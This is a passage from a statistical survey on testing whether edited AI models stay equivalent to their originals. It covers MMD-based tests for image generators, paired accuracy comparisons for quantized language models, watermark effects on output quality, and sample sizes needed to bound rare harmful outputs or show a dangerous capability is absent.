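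$$H_0:\ \mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)\ge\theta\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ \mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)<\theta.$$

MMD here is the distance itself, not its square. Because a distance cannot be negative, one one-sided test is enough. The same approach works with other distances. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (2025) describes bioequivalence work that compares patients' whole response distributions using the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is also the basis of FID.

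The ordinary two-sample test has the opposite null hypothesis, $P=Q$. With enough images, it rejects this hypothesis for any difference the kernel can detect, however small. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses such a test to check whether a company is serving the language model it advertises, and finds that it can detect quantization, watermarking and fine-tuning. But a developer who has deliberately edited a model already knows that it differs from the original. Even an unedited model can fail the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds that the MMD between copies of one language model can be quite large, and attributes this to differences in the software that runs them.

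### Two tests based on MMD

Liu and Gandy propose two tests of the equivalence hypotheses. Their normal test estimates the squared MMD from the two samples and computes

$$S=\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2-\theta^2}{\mathrm{SE}}.$$

It declares equivalence if $S$ is below −1.645, that is, if the upper 95% confidence limit for the squared distance is below $\theta^2$. Chen, Meintanis and Zhu (2021), in *Testing Semiparametric Model-Equivalence Hypotheses Based on the Characteristic Function*, had already proposed a version for two samples of equal size. They measured the distance between the distributions' characteristic functions (a kind of Fourier transform), which Liu and Gandy point out is in effect an MMD. Liu and Gandy extend the test to samples of different sizes.

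The bootstrap test avoids the normal approximation and relies on the triangle inequality. Let $\hat P$ and $\hat Q$ be the two samples, each treated as a distribution that gives every image in it equal weight. Going from $P$ to $Q$ by way of the samples cannot be shorter than going directly, so

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)\le\mathrm{MMD}(P,\hat P)+\mathrm{MMD}(\hat P,\hat Q)+\mathrm{MMD}(\hat Q,Q).$$

The middle term is the distance that the evaluator measures. The other two are sampling errors, and $E$ denotes their sum. If the true distance is at least $\theta$, the inequality implies that $\theta-\mathrm{MMD}(\hat P,\hat Q)$ is at most $E$. Let $\eta_{0.95}$ be the value that $E$ exceeds only 5% of the time. The test declares equivalence when

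$$\theta-\mathrm{MMD}(\hat P,\hat Q)>\eta_{0.95}.$$

If the null hypothesis is true, the test can declare equivalence only when $E$ exceeds $\eta_{0.95}$, so the probability of a false declaration is at most 5%.

The evaluator cannot calculate $E$ directly, because $P$ and $Q$ are unknown, but can approximate its distribution by resampling. They resample each set of images with replacement, measure the MMD between each resample and its original set, and add the two distances. They repeat this many times, and the 95th percentile of the sums estimates $\eta_{0.95}$. The measured distance has to be the plug-in estimate, because KID's unbiased estimate can be negative, so it is not a true distance between the samples and need not obey the triangle inequality.

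Liu and Gandy also give a version of each test for when $P$'s density has a known formula. These versions use the kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD), which needs samples only from $Q$. KSD uses the slope of the logarithm of $P$'s density to construct functions whose average under $P$ is zero, then measures how far their averages under $Q$ are from zero. The distribution of generated-image embeddings has no such formula, so the MMD tests are the relevant ones for image models.

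### Why the normal test is too lenient when the margin is small

For example, suppose each image has one feature with a variance of 1, the kernel is $k(x,y)=xy$, and the evaluator generates 200 images from each model. The MMD is then the absolute difference between the two means. The measured difference $\hat d$ has a standard error of 0.1, and the estimated standard error of $\hat d^2$ is $0.2\,|\hat d|$. This estimate shrinks with $|\hat d|$, so the test uses its smallest standard errors when chance has made the distance look too small.

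For example, suppose the margin is 0.2 and the true difference is also 0.2, so the models are not equivalent. A measured difference of 0.09 is 1.1 standard errors too low, which is not unusual. But it gives $S=(0.0081-0.04)/0.018=-1.8$, so the normal test declares equivalence. The table gives the chance of declaring equivalence both when the true difference equals the margin, where it should be at most 5%, and when there is no difference.

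| Margin | Normal test, difference equals margin | Bootstrap test, difference equals margin | Normal test, no difference | Bootstrap test, no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 11% | 1% | 92% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 1% | over 99% | 99% |

The normal test's error rate approaches its nominal 5% only when the margin is many standard errors wide. The bootstrap test is instead too conservative. Its error rate is well below 5% because it allows for the worst case, in which both sampling errors hide part of the true difference. Here $\eta_{0.95}$ is 0.22, so the bootstrap test can never declare equivalence with a margin of 0.2, even if the two samples have identical means.

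### Results on Gaussians, a Boltzmann machine and digits

Liu and Gandy tried their tests on three problems, repeating each experiment 100 times at the 5% level. The simplest used samples from a standard normal distribution and a target with the same variance but a shifted mean. They first set the margin to the KSD produced by a shift of 0.3 standard deviations and varied the sample size. When the true distance equalled the margin, the bootstrap test controlled its error rate even with moderate samples, but the normal test did not. They then fixed the sample size at 200 and tried margins corresponding to shifts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The normal test had more power at every margin, but it declared equivalence too often when the true distance was near the margin, especially for small margins.

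Chen, Meintanis and Zhu found fewer problems with their version. In 2,000 simulated trials per setting, its error rate was generally under control with 100 to 300 observations, with a few exceptions in higher dimensions and smaller samples. But their margin for normal distributions corresponded to a shift of two standard deviations in every dimension. That margin suits the normal approximation but would be too wide to show that an edit changed little.

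The next experiment used a restricted Boltzmann machine, an older type of generative model, with 50 observed and 10 hidden variables. Liu and Gandy added random noise to one set of its parameters and drew 500 samples from the altered model. Both KSD tests controlled their error rates. When they added no noise, the normal test always returned a result of equivalence, and the bootstrap test did so slightly more than 80% of the time.

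The experiment most like a model edit used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Liu and Gandy used images of the digit 1 as the original distribution and replaced a share $\varepsilon$ of them with images of the digit 3 to create the altered one. They applied the MMD tests directly to the 784 pixels. When the true distance was at or above the margin, the normal test indicated equivalence too often, but the bootstrap test did not. When $\varepsilon$ was zero, the bootstrap test indicated equivalence almost every time.

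With 100 repeats, an observed error rate of 5% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The experiments can therefore detect a true error rate of 15%, but they can't reliably distinguish 5% from 8%. Liu and Gandy chose the margin to guarantee a power of at least 80%, so the bootstrap test's high power on MNIST is weaker evidence than they suggest that the test is not overly conservative.

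### A margin chosen to give the test enough power

In the Boltzmann machine and MNIST experiments, the margin came from the formula

$$\theta=\theta'+\eta_{0.95}+\eta_{0.80}.$$

Here $\eta_{0.80}$ is the value that the total sampling error $E$ exceeds 20% of the time. With this margin, the bootstrap test has at least an 80% chance of declaring equivalence whenever the true distance is $\theta'$ or less. Liu and Gandy set $\theta'$ to zero on MNIST, so the 80% guarantee applies when the two distributions are identical.

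Both error quantiles shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, so an evaluator with fewer images gets a wider margin. Suppose the evaluator uses a Gaussian kernel whose width is the typical distance between two images, which is close to Liu and Gandy's choice. The average similarity between two different images is then about 0.6. If the embeddings vary in many directions, each sampling error is close to $\sqrt{0.4/n}$, and the margin is about $4\sqrt{0.4/n}$. Suppose also that the squared MMD between ruined images and the ones they replaced is 0.25, as in the earlier example. Ruining a share $\varepsilon$ of outputs then produces an MMD of $0.5\,\varepsilon$.

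| Images per model | Margin | Largest share of ruined outputs within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 1.6% |

With 100 images per model, an edit could ruin half of the outputs and still count as equivalent.

With very large samples, the margin causes the opposite problem. Liu and Gandy prove that if the true distance is greater than $\theta'$, the chance of declaring equivalence falls to zero as the samples grow. When $\theta'$ is zero, any real difference will eventually count as too large, which is the flaw in the ordinary two-sample test that equivalence testing was meant to fix. A positive $\theta'$ avoids this, but the evaluator then has to decide how large a distance is tolerable. The formula doesn't help with that decision, because the power-based margin is a detection limit based on how large a change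 the data could rule out, not how large a change matters.

As with a single score, it is more informative to report the smallest margin that the data support. For the bootstrap test, this is $\mathrm{MMD}(\hat P,\hat Q)+\eta_{0.95}$, an upper confidence limit for the true distance. *Testing equivalence to binary generalized linear models with application to logistic regression* (2026) calculates such a minimum tolerance for its own tests. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, also reports the tightest margin its data support instead of choosing one. In the example above, an edit that changed nothing would typically get a limit of about 0.022 with 10,000 images per model, so a reader who cares about a distance of 0.01 would know that the test had not ruled it out.

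### Obstacles to using the tests on image models

An evaluator might want to use KID's cubic kernel because existing software computes it. Liu and Gandy's proof for the resampling step assumes a bounded kernel, and the cubic kernel is unbounded in general. It is bounded on image embeddings, because pixel values have a limited range and so do the embeddings that a fixed network computes from them. But a few images with very large features could still dominate the result in a sample of ordinary size.

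Liu and Gandy also assume a characteristic kernel, and KID's kernel is not characteristic. The triangle inequality holds without that assumption, so the test would still limit false declarations that the distance is below $\theta$. The declaration would be weaker, though, because it would cover only the first three moments of the embeddings.

A Gaussian kernel is bounded and characteristic, but as *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) points out, the characteristic property concerns only distances of exactly zero. An equivalence test never shows that the distance is zero, so the evaluator still has to know how different two models can be when their MMD is, say, 0.02. That depends on the embedding and the kernel's width. Liu and Gandy set the width from the data, as is common, but then the same margin can stand for different amounts of change in different studies,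 so an evaluator who fixes the margin in advance should fix the width too.

Other distances are easier to interpret. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) favours total variation for comparing language models, partly because it always lies between 0 and 1. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event, so a value of 0.01 means that no kind of output has become more than 1 percentage point more or less common. MMD can't be interpreted this way, and Liu and Gandy list a more intuitive interpretation of the margin as future work.

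An equivalence test also misses changes that its distance measure misses, such as rare damage or the edit in the earlier example that swaps cats and dogs. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) similarly warns that, for predicted microscope images, KID and FID cannot test whether the prediction for each cell is correct. *Model Equality Testing* compares the joint distribution of prompts and outputs, which would expose the swap.

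### Calibrating the margin with degraded copies

As with an FID margin, one way to give $\theta$ a meaning is to measure the distance that a known amount of damage produces. In their simulations, Chen, Meintanis and Zhu chose a benchmark shift between two distributions, estimated the resulting distance from 5,000 simulated draws, and used that distance as the margin. Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2024), in *Refereeing the Referees*, deformed a reference distribution by an adjustable amount and found the smallest deformation that each of several ordinary two-sample tests could detect. They wanted to compare the tests' sensitivity, but the same procedure translates a distance into an amount of damage.

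The following version for edited image models is a proposal that builds on these precedents:

1. Fix the embedding, the kernel and its width.
2. List the kinds of damage that would matter to users, and decide how severe each could be before it became unacceptable.
3. Damage images from the original model to that degree, and measure their MMD from a separate set of undamaged images, using as many images as possible.
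4. Set $\theta$ to the smallest of these distances before testing the edited model.

Published papers already describe suitable kinds of damage. *APEX* (2026), which introduces an embedding-based metric, uses blur, noise, JPEG compression and colour shifts. It also requires the distance to rise steadily with severity, and an evaluator should check this before relying on the calibration. *Beyond Realism* (2026) imitates a loss of diversity by replacing a chosen fraction of the generated examples in each class with copies of a single one.

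The equivalence margin is easy to set for damage that affects only some prompts, because the MMD is proportional to the share of ruined outputs. The evaluator can measure the MMD when every affected output is ruined and multiply it by the largest tolerable share.

A margin set this way rules out the listed kinds of damage at the chosen severity or worse, but like the blur-based margin for FID, it may miss other kinds. Readers can still judge a margin of "less than the effect of ruining 1% of outputs" much more easily than one of 0.005.

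Calibration can also show that a planned test is far too small. With the figures above, ruining 1% of outputs creates a distance of 0.005, and the bootstrap test would need about 260,000 images per model for a good chance of ruling that out. An evaluator may suspect that the damage is concentrated in 5% of the prompts, where it would ruin one output in five. Testing only those prompts raises the margin to 0.1, so about 640 images per model would be enough.

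## Preserved accuracy in language models: paired comparisons

Developers who compress or otherwise modify a language model usually support claims of no degradation with its accuracy on benchmarks whose questions have right and wrong answers. The original and modified models can answer the same questions, so an evaluator can compare them question by question. Suppose the original model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the modified model answers 790. The table shows one way this could happen.

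| | Edited model right | Edited model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 750 | 50 |
| Original model wrong | 40 | 160 |

The edited model lost 50 correct answers and gained 40, a net loss of 1 percentage point. The other 910 questions don't affect the change, because both models got them right or both got them wrong. The disagreement rate is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right, here 9%.

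To find the standard error of the change, score each question −1 if only the original model is right, +1 if only the edited model is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the change in accuracy, $\theta$. The squared score is 1 whenever the models disagree, so its average is the disagreement rate, $r$. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so with $n$ independent questions

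$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{r-\theta^2}{n}.$$

The term $\theta^2$ is usually negligible. In the example, the standard error is 0.95 points. An evaluator who treated the two runs as independent would get 1.8 points and need 3.6 times as many questions to reach the same precision. In the first section, detecting a drop from 80% to 75% with 80% power took about 1,100 items per model. If both models answer the same items and disagree on 10% of them, about 310 are enough.

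### McNemar's test

The statistician Quinn McNemar showed in 1947 that testing whether two paired proportions differ requires only the cases where the pair disagrees. For two language models, these are the questions that only one model answers correctly. If the models are equally accurate, each such question is equally likely to favour either one. McNemar's test compares $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$ with a chi-square distribution, where $b$ is the number of answers that went from right to wrong and $c$ is the number that went from wrong to right.

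Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, use an exact one-sided version to look for losses. The p-value is the probability of at least $b$ heads in $b+c$ fair tosses:

$$p=\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}.$$

With 50 losses and 40 gains, $p$ is 0.17. If the edited model had instead lost 12 answers and gained 2, the two accuracies would still be 80% and 79%, but $p$ would be 0.006. Readers therefore can't run the test from the accuracies alone.

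### Answers that change when nothing should

Kübler and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 8B, a small public language model, on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. They first made four changes that in theory should not affect the model's answers: rerunning the same command, using different software, using one GPU instead of eight, and using an older type of GPU. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

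Rounding can change some of a model's answers. Computers store the model's numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can give slightly different results. A tiny difference can change which word the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. Changed answers are therefore evidence of damage only if those that became wrong outnumber those that became right by more than chance would explain.

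| Model and change | Change in accuracy (points) | Disagreement rate | p-value, all questions pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, same command rerun | +0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| 8B, older type of GPU | +0.14 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| 8B, 8-bit numbers (FP8) | +0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| 8B, 8-bit attention and cache | −0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.6% | below 0.00001 |
| 70B, 8-bit attention and cache | −0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 |

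The third and fourth rows have almost the same disagreement rate, but only the fourth shows a loss. A developer who ignored drops of up to 2 points would have missed it.

Kübler and colleagues combine the evidence from several benchmarks in three ways:

- The pooled test adds up the losses and gains across all benchmarks, so large benchmarks count for more. It works best when the damage is widespread.
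- The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the largest $(b-c)/\sqrt{b+c}$ and uses simulation to find how large that maximum would get by chance. It works best when only one benchmark is affected.
- Fisher's method combines the benchmarks' separate p-values, and its strengths lie between those of the other two.

They flag a model if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 0.05. The false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, although it was lower in their simulations. They also flag an 8-bit version of the 8B model that lost only 0.11 points overall. The loss may be concentrated in one benchmark, or the flag may be a false alarm.

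They write that their tests let them confidently attribute a drop of 0.3% to real degradation. This is too strong for the last row of the table, because its pooled p-value of 0.025 is the smallest of three and they tested four versions of the 70B model. Another version's accuracy fell by 39 points, but by much less when they spot-checked it with other software. The likely cause was a bug in the software that ran the model, so an evaluation also tests that software.

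These tests can't establish equivalence, but readers can check for it using the published standard errors. For the FP8 version of the 8B model, the 90% interval for the change runs from −0.27 to +0.35 points, which is good evidence that any loss on these questions is below half a point.

### How many questions an equivalence claim needs

By the 90% interval rule, a model passes an equivalence test with margin $\Delta$ if its estimated change is less than $\Delta-z_{1-\alpha}\,\mathrm{SE}$ from zero, where $z_{1-\alpha}$ is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. If the true change is zero, the estimate is approximately normal around zero, and the probability that this happens is

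$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{SE}}-z_{1-\alpha}\right)-1.$$

Setting this equal to the desired power, $1-\beta$, gives $\Delta/\mathrm{SE}=z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta/2}$. Since the standard error is $\sqrt{r/n}$ when the true change is zero,

$$n\approx\frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta/2})^2\,r}{\Delta^2}.$$

For 80% power, $z_{1-\beta/2}$ is 1.28 and the formula becomes $n\approx8.56\,r/\Delta^2$. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions.

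*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applies a similar formula to two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B, made with the quantization methods GPTQ and AWQ. Their average accuracies on 1,000 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K were 74.3% and 73.7%. The two versions disagreed on 17.66% of the problems, and Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems. With 1,000 problems, the 90% interval for one pair of models extends 2.2 points to either side, so even identical scores would not have shown equivalence within that margin.

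The formula above uses $z_{1-\beta/2}$ and gives about 3,780 problems, while Singh gets 2,730 by using $z_{1-\beta}$, which is 0.84. Singh's z-value is right for a non-inferiority test, which can fail only through an apparent loss. An equivalence test can also fail through an apparent gain, so its power with 2,730 problems is about 60% instead of the intended 80%. Both sample sizes assume that the true change is zero. If one version were 1 point worse, the evaluator would need about 10,900 problems to show that the difference is below 2 points.

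The table gives the sample size required for a 2-point margin on four benchmarks, using the median disagreement rate that Singh found between compressed models and their originals.

| Benchmark | Median disagreement rate | Singh's count | Count for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 3.4% | 519 | 720 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
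| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs only about a third as many questions, because the number needed depends on how often the models disagree. The correction matters in practice for GSM8K, whose 1,319 test problems are enough by Singh's count but too few for 80% power.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving time by removing questions whose outcome rarely changes. They ran the original 8B model ten times with some randomness on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and found 5,604 whose outcome never changed. The remaining questions included 89% of the disagreements caused by the 8-bit attention and cache, and 86% of those caused by 4-bit weights. Testing only the remaining questions is a good way to search for damage, but it is riskier for an equivalence claim, because the evaluator has to assume that the models agree on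 the removed questions, and the 4-bit model disagreed with the original on 356 of them.

### What the public record shows about compressed models

Singh also collected published question-level results for 1,707 combinations of a compressed model and a task. The median disagreement rate was 12.0%, about five times the median net change in accuracy, which was 2.2 points in either direction. In 145 cases the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those it got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

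The factor of five depends on the number of questions. Most of the 1,707 cases are single MMLU subjects, which have about 250 questions on average. If two equally accurate models disagreed on 12% of 250 questions, their scores would differ by more than 1.5 points about half the time, so much of the typical net change may be noise. A larger benchmark would reduce the noise but not the disagreement rate, so the factor would be higher. For the FP8 model that Kübler and colleagues tested on 25,282 questions, it was over 200.

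In about 71% of cases, the data showed neither equivalence within 2 points nor a significant difference. These are results that someone chose to publish, mostly for community-made versions of 2023 models, so they don't show how compression performs in general.

Singh then audited claims that compressed models match their originals, taken from research papers, model cards (the pages that describe a released model) and software vendors' documentation. Of the 16 eligible sources:

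- None stated an equivalence margin in advance.
- None released question-level results for the tasks that the claim was about, though three did so for other tasks.
- Ten made the claim only in words such as "negligible".
- Five gave too little information for a numerical check.

Ten of the other 11 sources used enough questions for a 2-point margin, even if the disagreement rate was fairly high. The exception was the paper that introduced GPTQ, which used 1,838 questions. Singh treats this case as undecided because the requirement ranges from 1,364 to 4,328, depending on the assumed disagreement rate. Correcting for 80% power raises the lower figure to about 1,890, so the paper falls slightly short even at the lower assumed disagreement rate. The other ten still have enough questions after the correction. No source reported its disagreement rate, so all of these requirements use rates from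 other models.

Singh stresses that the audit concerns the evidence and does not show that any claim is false. The GPTQ paper's claim that little accuracy was lost may well be true, but a reader can't confirm it from the reported evaluation.

Claims about a compression method must also allow for randomness in the compression, because GPTQ and AWQ both use a sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Singh compressed four models with both methods, using five different text samples, and tested them on two benchmarks. In five of the eight comparisons, which method was more accurate depended on the sample. On MMLU, accuracy varied between samples by up to 5.9 times the standard error from the choice of questions.

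The scoring must also stay the same. In one of Singh's runs, changing the rule for extracting final answers raised accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same model outputs. The stricter rule had rejected many correct answers because they contained a dollar sign.

### Stable quality does not imply stable refusals

Even a precise accuracy comparison can't detect damage to behaviour that the benchmark doesn't test. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) asked whether a quantized model that keeps its quality also keeps refusing harmful requests. The study covers six models with up to about 7 billion parameters, each in several formats, for 51 combinations of model and format. Each combination received 735 prompts for quality and general ability and 468 for safety.

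Kadadekar calls a combination "hidden-danger" if its quality score fell by no more than 2 points but its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine combinations met this definition, and a tenth narrowly missed it. Seven of the nine were among the 11 models compressed to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ. The table shows some of them, with quality measured by BERTScore, which compares an answer's meaning with that of a reference answer.

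| Model and method | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

The first model's quality score rose by 8.5 points, so it was not really stable. A two-sided rule that flagged any change of more than 2 points would have caught four of the nine hidden-danger models, including the three worst. The other five would still have passed, with refusal rates 12 to 23 points lower. Milder quantization was much safer, and none of the 22 combinations in the four least compressed formats (roughly 4 to 8 bits per weight) met the definition of hidden danger.

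Drops of 55 points or more are far too large to be sampling error. The smallest drops are less certain, because Kadadekar gives no intervals for them and describes the refusal data as 100 prompts per combination. If a compressed model and its original disagreed on 20% of 100 prompts, a 12-point drop would have a standard error of more than 4 points. Kadadekar also chose these cases from 45 compressed models because their drops were large, which tends to exaggerate the smaller drops. Language models judged the responses. A second judge agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 responses and did not change the classification of any of the ten combinations.

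Kadadekar also found that for all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each correlation is very noisy with so few formats per model. If the signs were random, any given pairing would have mixed signs across six models 97% of the time. The individual failures are much stronger evidence that a developer has to test refusals directly.

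### Watermarking: a live test with millions of responses

An evaluator who can't pair the outputs can compensate with a very large sample. In 2024 Google did this for SynthID-Text, a watermark for language models. At each step the model draws several candidate words from its usual distribution, and a secret key influences which one it uses. A detector with the same key can recognise the pattern. In the version Google tested, the watermark doesn't change the probability of any single response when averaged over possible keys, but it makes responses to the same prompt less varied.

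In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) randomly sent equal numbers of queries to watermarked and ordinary versions of the Gemini chatbot and analysed about 20 million responses. Among users who clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was significant.

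This result is much more informative than most non-significant ones because the sample was so large. The article does not give the width of the interval or the number of clicks. If 1% of responses received a click and 80% of the clicks were positive, the 95% interval would extend about 0.35 points to either side, which is narrow enough to rule out a 1-point fall in approval. Damage limited to one uncommon kind of response could still go unnoticed. If 5% of the clicks concerned computer code and the watermark lowered approval of code by 3 points, the overall rate would fall by only 0.15 points.

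The question became more pressing in August 2026, when the EU AI Act began to require providers to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic announced that text from its new Claude models would carry a watermark based on SynthID-Text, and users objected that the watermark would damage code. Anthropic says on its support site that the watermark does not change the meaning, quality or readability of a response.

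In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They generated responses to 500 prompts with and without the watermark using the same seed, and a third set without the watermark using a different seed to measure ordinary variation. They set the equivalence margins in advance. On prose, both models stayed within every margin, and the watermark had no larger effect than changing the seed.

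The same comparison on 364 programming problems used ten attempts at each and a margin of 5 points. With the watermark, the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 61.4% to 61.8% on Gemma and fell from 63.8% to 60.7% on Llama. The 95% interval for Llama's loss excluded zero and extended just past the margin. The 90% interval used in an equivalence test would probably have stayed within the margin. Llama would then have passed the test despite losing about one in 20 of its correct programs, so a 5-point margin is too wide to support a claim that code quality is unchanged.

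The loss on Llama is surprising for a watermark that should leave each response's distribution unchanged. That guarantee holds on average over keys, so if Nemecek and colleagues used the same keys throughout, the loss may be specific to those keys. Repeating the test with other keys would help settle this.

Neither result shows how the watermark affects Claude, whose settings are not public. Users can't turn the watermark off, so outsiders can't generate the matched responses that a paired test needs. Nemecek and colleagues therefore call on providers to release such responses.

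## How safety evaluations should report uncertainty

Developers claim that a safeguard left the model useful, meaning that it still answers ordinary questions correctly and doesn't refuse them. They also claim that an edit, such as quantization, did not make harmful behaviour more frequent. A few thousand paired items usually give a useful interval for the first claim, because wrong answers are common enough. For the second, harmful behaviour may be so rare that it never appears in the test, in which case the measured change is zero even if the edit made that behaviour more frequent.

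### What zero failures can rule out

If a model gives a harmful answer at rate $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Zero failures in 300 trials give an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. Lowering that bound to 0.1% requires 2,995 trials with no failures, or about 4,740 with one failure.

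When an evaluation finds no failures, the ordinary standard error, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is zero, so the confidence interval has no width and wrongly suggests that the model is perfectly safe. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested intervals based on this standard error on simulated evaluations whose true pass rates ranged evenly from 0 to 1. With 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The problem is worse for rare events. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, 300 trials produce no failures 22% of the time, and the zero-width interval then misses the true rate. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which both keep a sensible width at 0% and 100%. For zero failures in 300 trials, the two-sided 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 1.3%.

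Showing that an edit did not increase harm requires comparing two rates, which usually takes more data than bounding one. Suppose an edit raises the rate of harmful answers from 0.1% to 0.5%. With 300 prompts per model, there is about a one-in-six chance that neither model gives a harmful answer and the evaluation misses the fivefold increase. If both true rates are 0.1% and failures in the two models are unrelated, the evaluator needs about 12,400 prompts per model for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of 0.1 percentage points.

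### Concluding that a dangerous capability is absent

Before releasing a model, developers also test whether it has dangerous capabilities. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this as a one-sided test. The null hypothesis is that the model's success rate on a dangerous task is at least $p_0$, a safety threshold. Evaluators conclude that the capability is absent, meaning that the success rate is below $p_0$, only if they reject this hypothesis. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply their exact tests to published data and find that several widely cited evaluations reporting an absent capability have too little statistical power for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims imply.

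Power matters here because a safe model can fail the test by chance. The table is based on an exact test at the 5% level against a threshold of 1%.

| Successes allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

Requiring a perfect record takes the fewest trials, but a model with a rate of 0.1% will fail the test about a quarter of the time. A model with half the threshold rate will usually fail all three versions of the test, and the evaluator would need far more trials to show that it is below the threshold.

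The evaluator must choose the number of allowed successes before starting. Someone who plans for 299 trials, sees one success and continues to 473 gives the model a second chance to pass, which raises the false-pass rate above 5%.

A sequential test lets the evaluator stop early without this problem. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which updates a likelihood ratio after every trial. In a test comparing a true rate of 0.1% with one of 1%, the ratio starts at 1. Each clean trial multiplies it by 1.009, because clean trials are slightly more likely at the lower rate, and each success divides it by ten. With the usual boundaries for a 5% error rate and 92% power, the evaluator concludes that the capability is below the threshold if the ratio reaches about 18, and stops without that conclusion if it falls to about 0.08. A model with no successes passes after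 322 trials instead of 473, and one success adds about 250 trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that the test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

They also provide corrections for testing many capabilities at once. With a Bonferroni correction for ten capabilities, each needs 528 clean trials instead of 299. A single claim that all ten are absent needs no correction, as with equivalence tests on several metrics.

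### How much a clean benchmark proves

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how strongly a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a developer hopes that a safeguard has halved the rate of harmful answers. If $p$ is the old rate, a clean result on $n$ prompts favours the lower rate by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1-p/2}{1-p}\right)^n.$$

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model's old rate of harmful responses was 1%, a run with no harmful responses favours a new rate of 0.5% over the old one by about 14 to 1. If the old rate was 0.1%, the same result favours 0.05% by only 1.3 to 1, which is hardly any evidence. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks can support claims about common harms but are far too small for rare ones.

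The number of prompts needed also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur considers a case where releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates seem equally likely beforehand. If the old rate is 1%, 915 clean trials are enough. At 0.1% the number is 9,204, and at 0.01% it is 92,097. With at most 100,000 trials, a clean result cannot even double the odds in favour of safety if the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

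When Kaur compares a 1% rate of harmful answers with a lower rate, a clean run of AdvBench and a run with one harmful answer both support the lower rate, though the clean run is stronger evidence. A model with a 1% rate would be expected to give about five harmful answers, so a single one favours the lower rate by 7 to 1. One harmful answer becomes evidence of danger only when the rates being compared are much lower.

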